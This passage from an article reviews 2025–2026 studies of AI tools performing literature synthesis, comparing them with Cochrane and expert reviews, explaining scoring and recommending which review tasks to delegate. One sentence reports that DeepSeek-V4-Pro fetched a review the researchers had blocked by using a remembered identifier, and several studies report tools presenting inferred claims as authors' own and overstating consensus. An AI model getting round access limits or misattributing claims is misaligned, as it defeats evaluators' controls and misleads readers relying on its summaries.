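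The second trial covered 12 studies of AI in qualitative research. ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised single papers very well. When asked what limitations the studies had found, however, they listed points the papers only mentioned, often from other people's work. In the homework example, this would mean crediting study H with a gain because its introduction cites study A. A stricter request for results shortened the answers but did not fully solve the problem.

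Pizard and colleagues often found a text useful at first glance and changed their minds after a closer reading. They conclude that checking an AI synthesis may take at least as much work as writing one by hand.

### Comparisons with published systematic reviews

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared AI conclusions with those of Cochrane's medical reviews. They used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended and, in the stricter condition, blocked access to them. An LLM split each conclusion into single facts and compared the two sets. Precision measures how well the review supports the AI's facts:

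precision = (supported facts / all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts)

Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the AI's text covers, and F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the AI's text contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, and covers 4 of the review's 10 conclusions. Precision is 0.5 (the share of facts supported) × 0.9 (the share not contradicted) = 0.45, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.42.

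The best of the eight systems in the main test, OpenAI's o3 deep research, scored 0.34 with the reviews blocked and 0.51 with them available. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 with the reviews blocked. Jung and colleagues also read 20 records of agents' work. They found synthesis failures, such as overstating very uncertain evidence, in 18 of them and search or source-selection errors in only 6.

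Between 45% and 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. This measure penalizes long answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of facts, a flawless conclusion with 20 facts would have a 46% chance of at least one flag. The two doctors who labelled a sample of the facts agreed on only 69% of them. A true statement also lowers the score if the review does not support it.

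*Social determinants of health and periodontal disease in U.S. adults* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares free AI tools with its authors' own review of seven studies on gum disease and social conditions. ChatGPT-5.5 filled in 98% of the required items and Gemini 3.5 filled in 96%, but they scored only 71% and 70% for agreement with the experts' summaries. About one item in eight contained something the study did not support, mostly under limitations and future research. The tools inferred what a study's authors might have said and reported it as the authors' own statement. They also listed smoking as a social condition, although the framework behind the review treats it as a behaviour.

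Screening may be easier to share between people and machines. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), AI agents repeated the selection of trials for a published review of cancer treatments. The agents agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 records and left the other 100 to two human reviewers, who accepted 24. Together, the agents and reviewers accepted 21 of the 29 trials in the published review. The reviewers also accepted 15 trials that the published review does not include, some of which may be newer. An expert review is therefore a useful but incomplete standard.

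In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports that PubMed and four AI tools together missed 26 of the 59 studies used in four human reviews. The tools returned at most about ten articles per query, so deeper searches might have found more.

### Expert grading as a method

Statement-level audits compare a sentence with its source, but a specialist can also notice a missing argument, a misused term or a mistake that several sources share. Non-experts are poor substitutes. *Deep Research Agents* describes a test in which they could hardly tell a medical review by OpenAI's tool from one written by a person.

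Specialists still need the audit, because an expert who only reads the text can easily miss a wrong quotation that sounds plausible. Schultz found the referee's sentence by checking quotations against the articles.

These studies often have too few raters because grading takes so long. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger design. Ten specialists each wrote a summary on one question, then graded unlabelled summaries by people and AI on five other questions, so each text had five raters. This took more than 120 hours. The human summaries scored 9.14 out of 10 for correctness and those of the best model, Claude Sonnet, scored 9.12. Yet when specialists compared four summaries of the same question, they preferred the human one in 26 of 50 cases. They valued the choice of information,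 the references and the authors' judgement. The models are now old, but the result shows that correctness scores can leave out things experts care about.

Raters may also have taken a side in the dispute. Schultz's review argues that writers should keep to the 1968 definition of the plume. Four of the ten themes in the test came from concerns in that review, and the researchers counted any departure from the review's database as an error, so a tool that defended the wider usage could lose marks for it. Reporting the two reviewers' marks separately helps, but a better test would include a specialist who disagrees with Schultz. The other tests have a similar weakness. One of the two raters in the study by Shafqat and colleagues belonged to the research team, and Pizard graded the AI against syntheses he had worked on.

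Models may also have seen the expert review in training. The 2025 plume review, for example, had been public for more than a year. Shafqat and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on news items from before and after the models' training ended, and found no drop on the later ones. But they tested details such as titles and authors, which is weak evidence of whether a model remembers an expert's conclusions. Using unpublished syntheses or very recent reviews for the comparison gives better protection. Even then, Jung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used a remembered document identifier to fetch a review they had blocked.

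Each study covers one field, and the plume and gum disease tests ran each tool only once. Newer models may do better, and results on storms may not carry over to moral or political disputes.

### What to delegate

The evidence supports giving AI tools the parts of a review that a person can check quickly, and keeping a specialist for the rest.

| Part of the review | Work for an AI tool | Work for a specialist |
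|---|---|---|
| Searching | Run many queries, with library access | Look for older work and for publishers that block the tool |
| Screening | Sort out clear cases | Decide the cases on which several agents disagree, and sample the rejected ones |
| Recording claims | Copy quotations, titles and dates | Decide what key terms mean in each source and whose claim it is |
| Combining positions | Draft a list of positions with sources for and against | Judge agreement, certainty and what is missing |
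| Proposing research | Collect the gaps that authors name | Choose the ones worth studying |

In the homework example, a tool could reliably copy the results of G and H. A specialist would also ask whether both studies mean the same thing by "homework". If G studied reading with a parent and H studied arithmetic worksheets, the two do not support a single position.

Users who can't consult a specialist can still ask an AI tool for each position, who holds it and the exact quotations. They should be wary of any claim about what the whole field believes, since the tools overstated agreement on both the Spanish plume and the AMOC.
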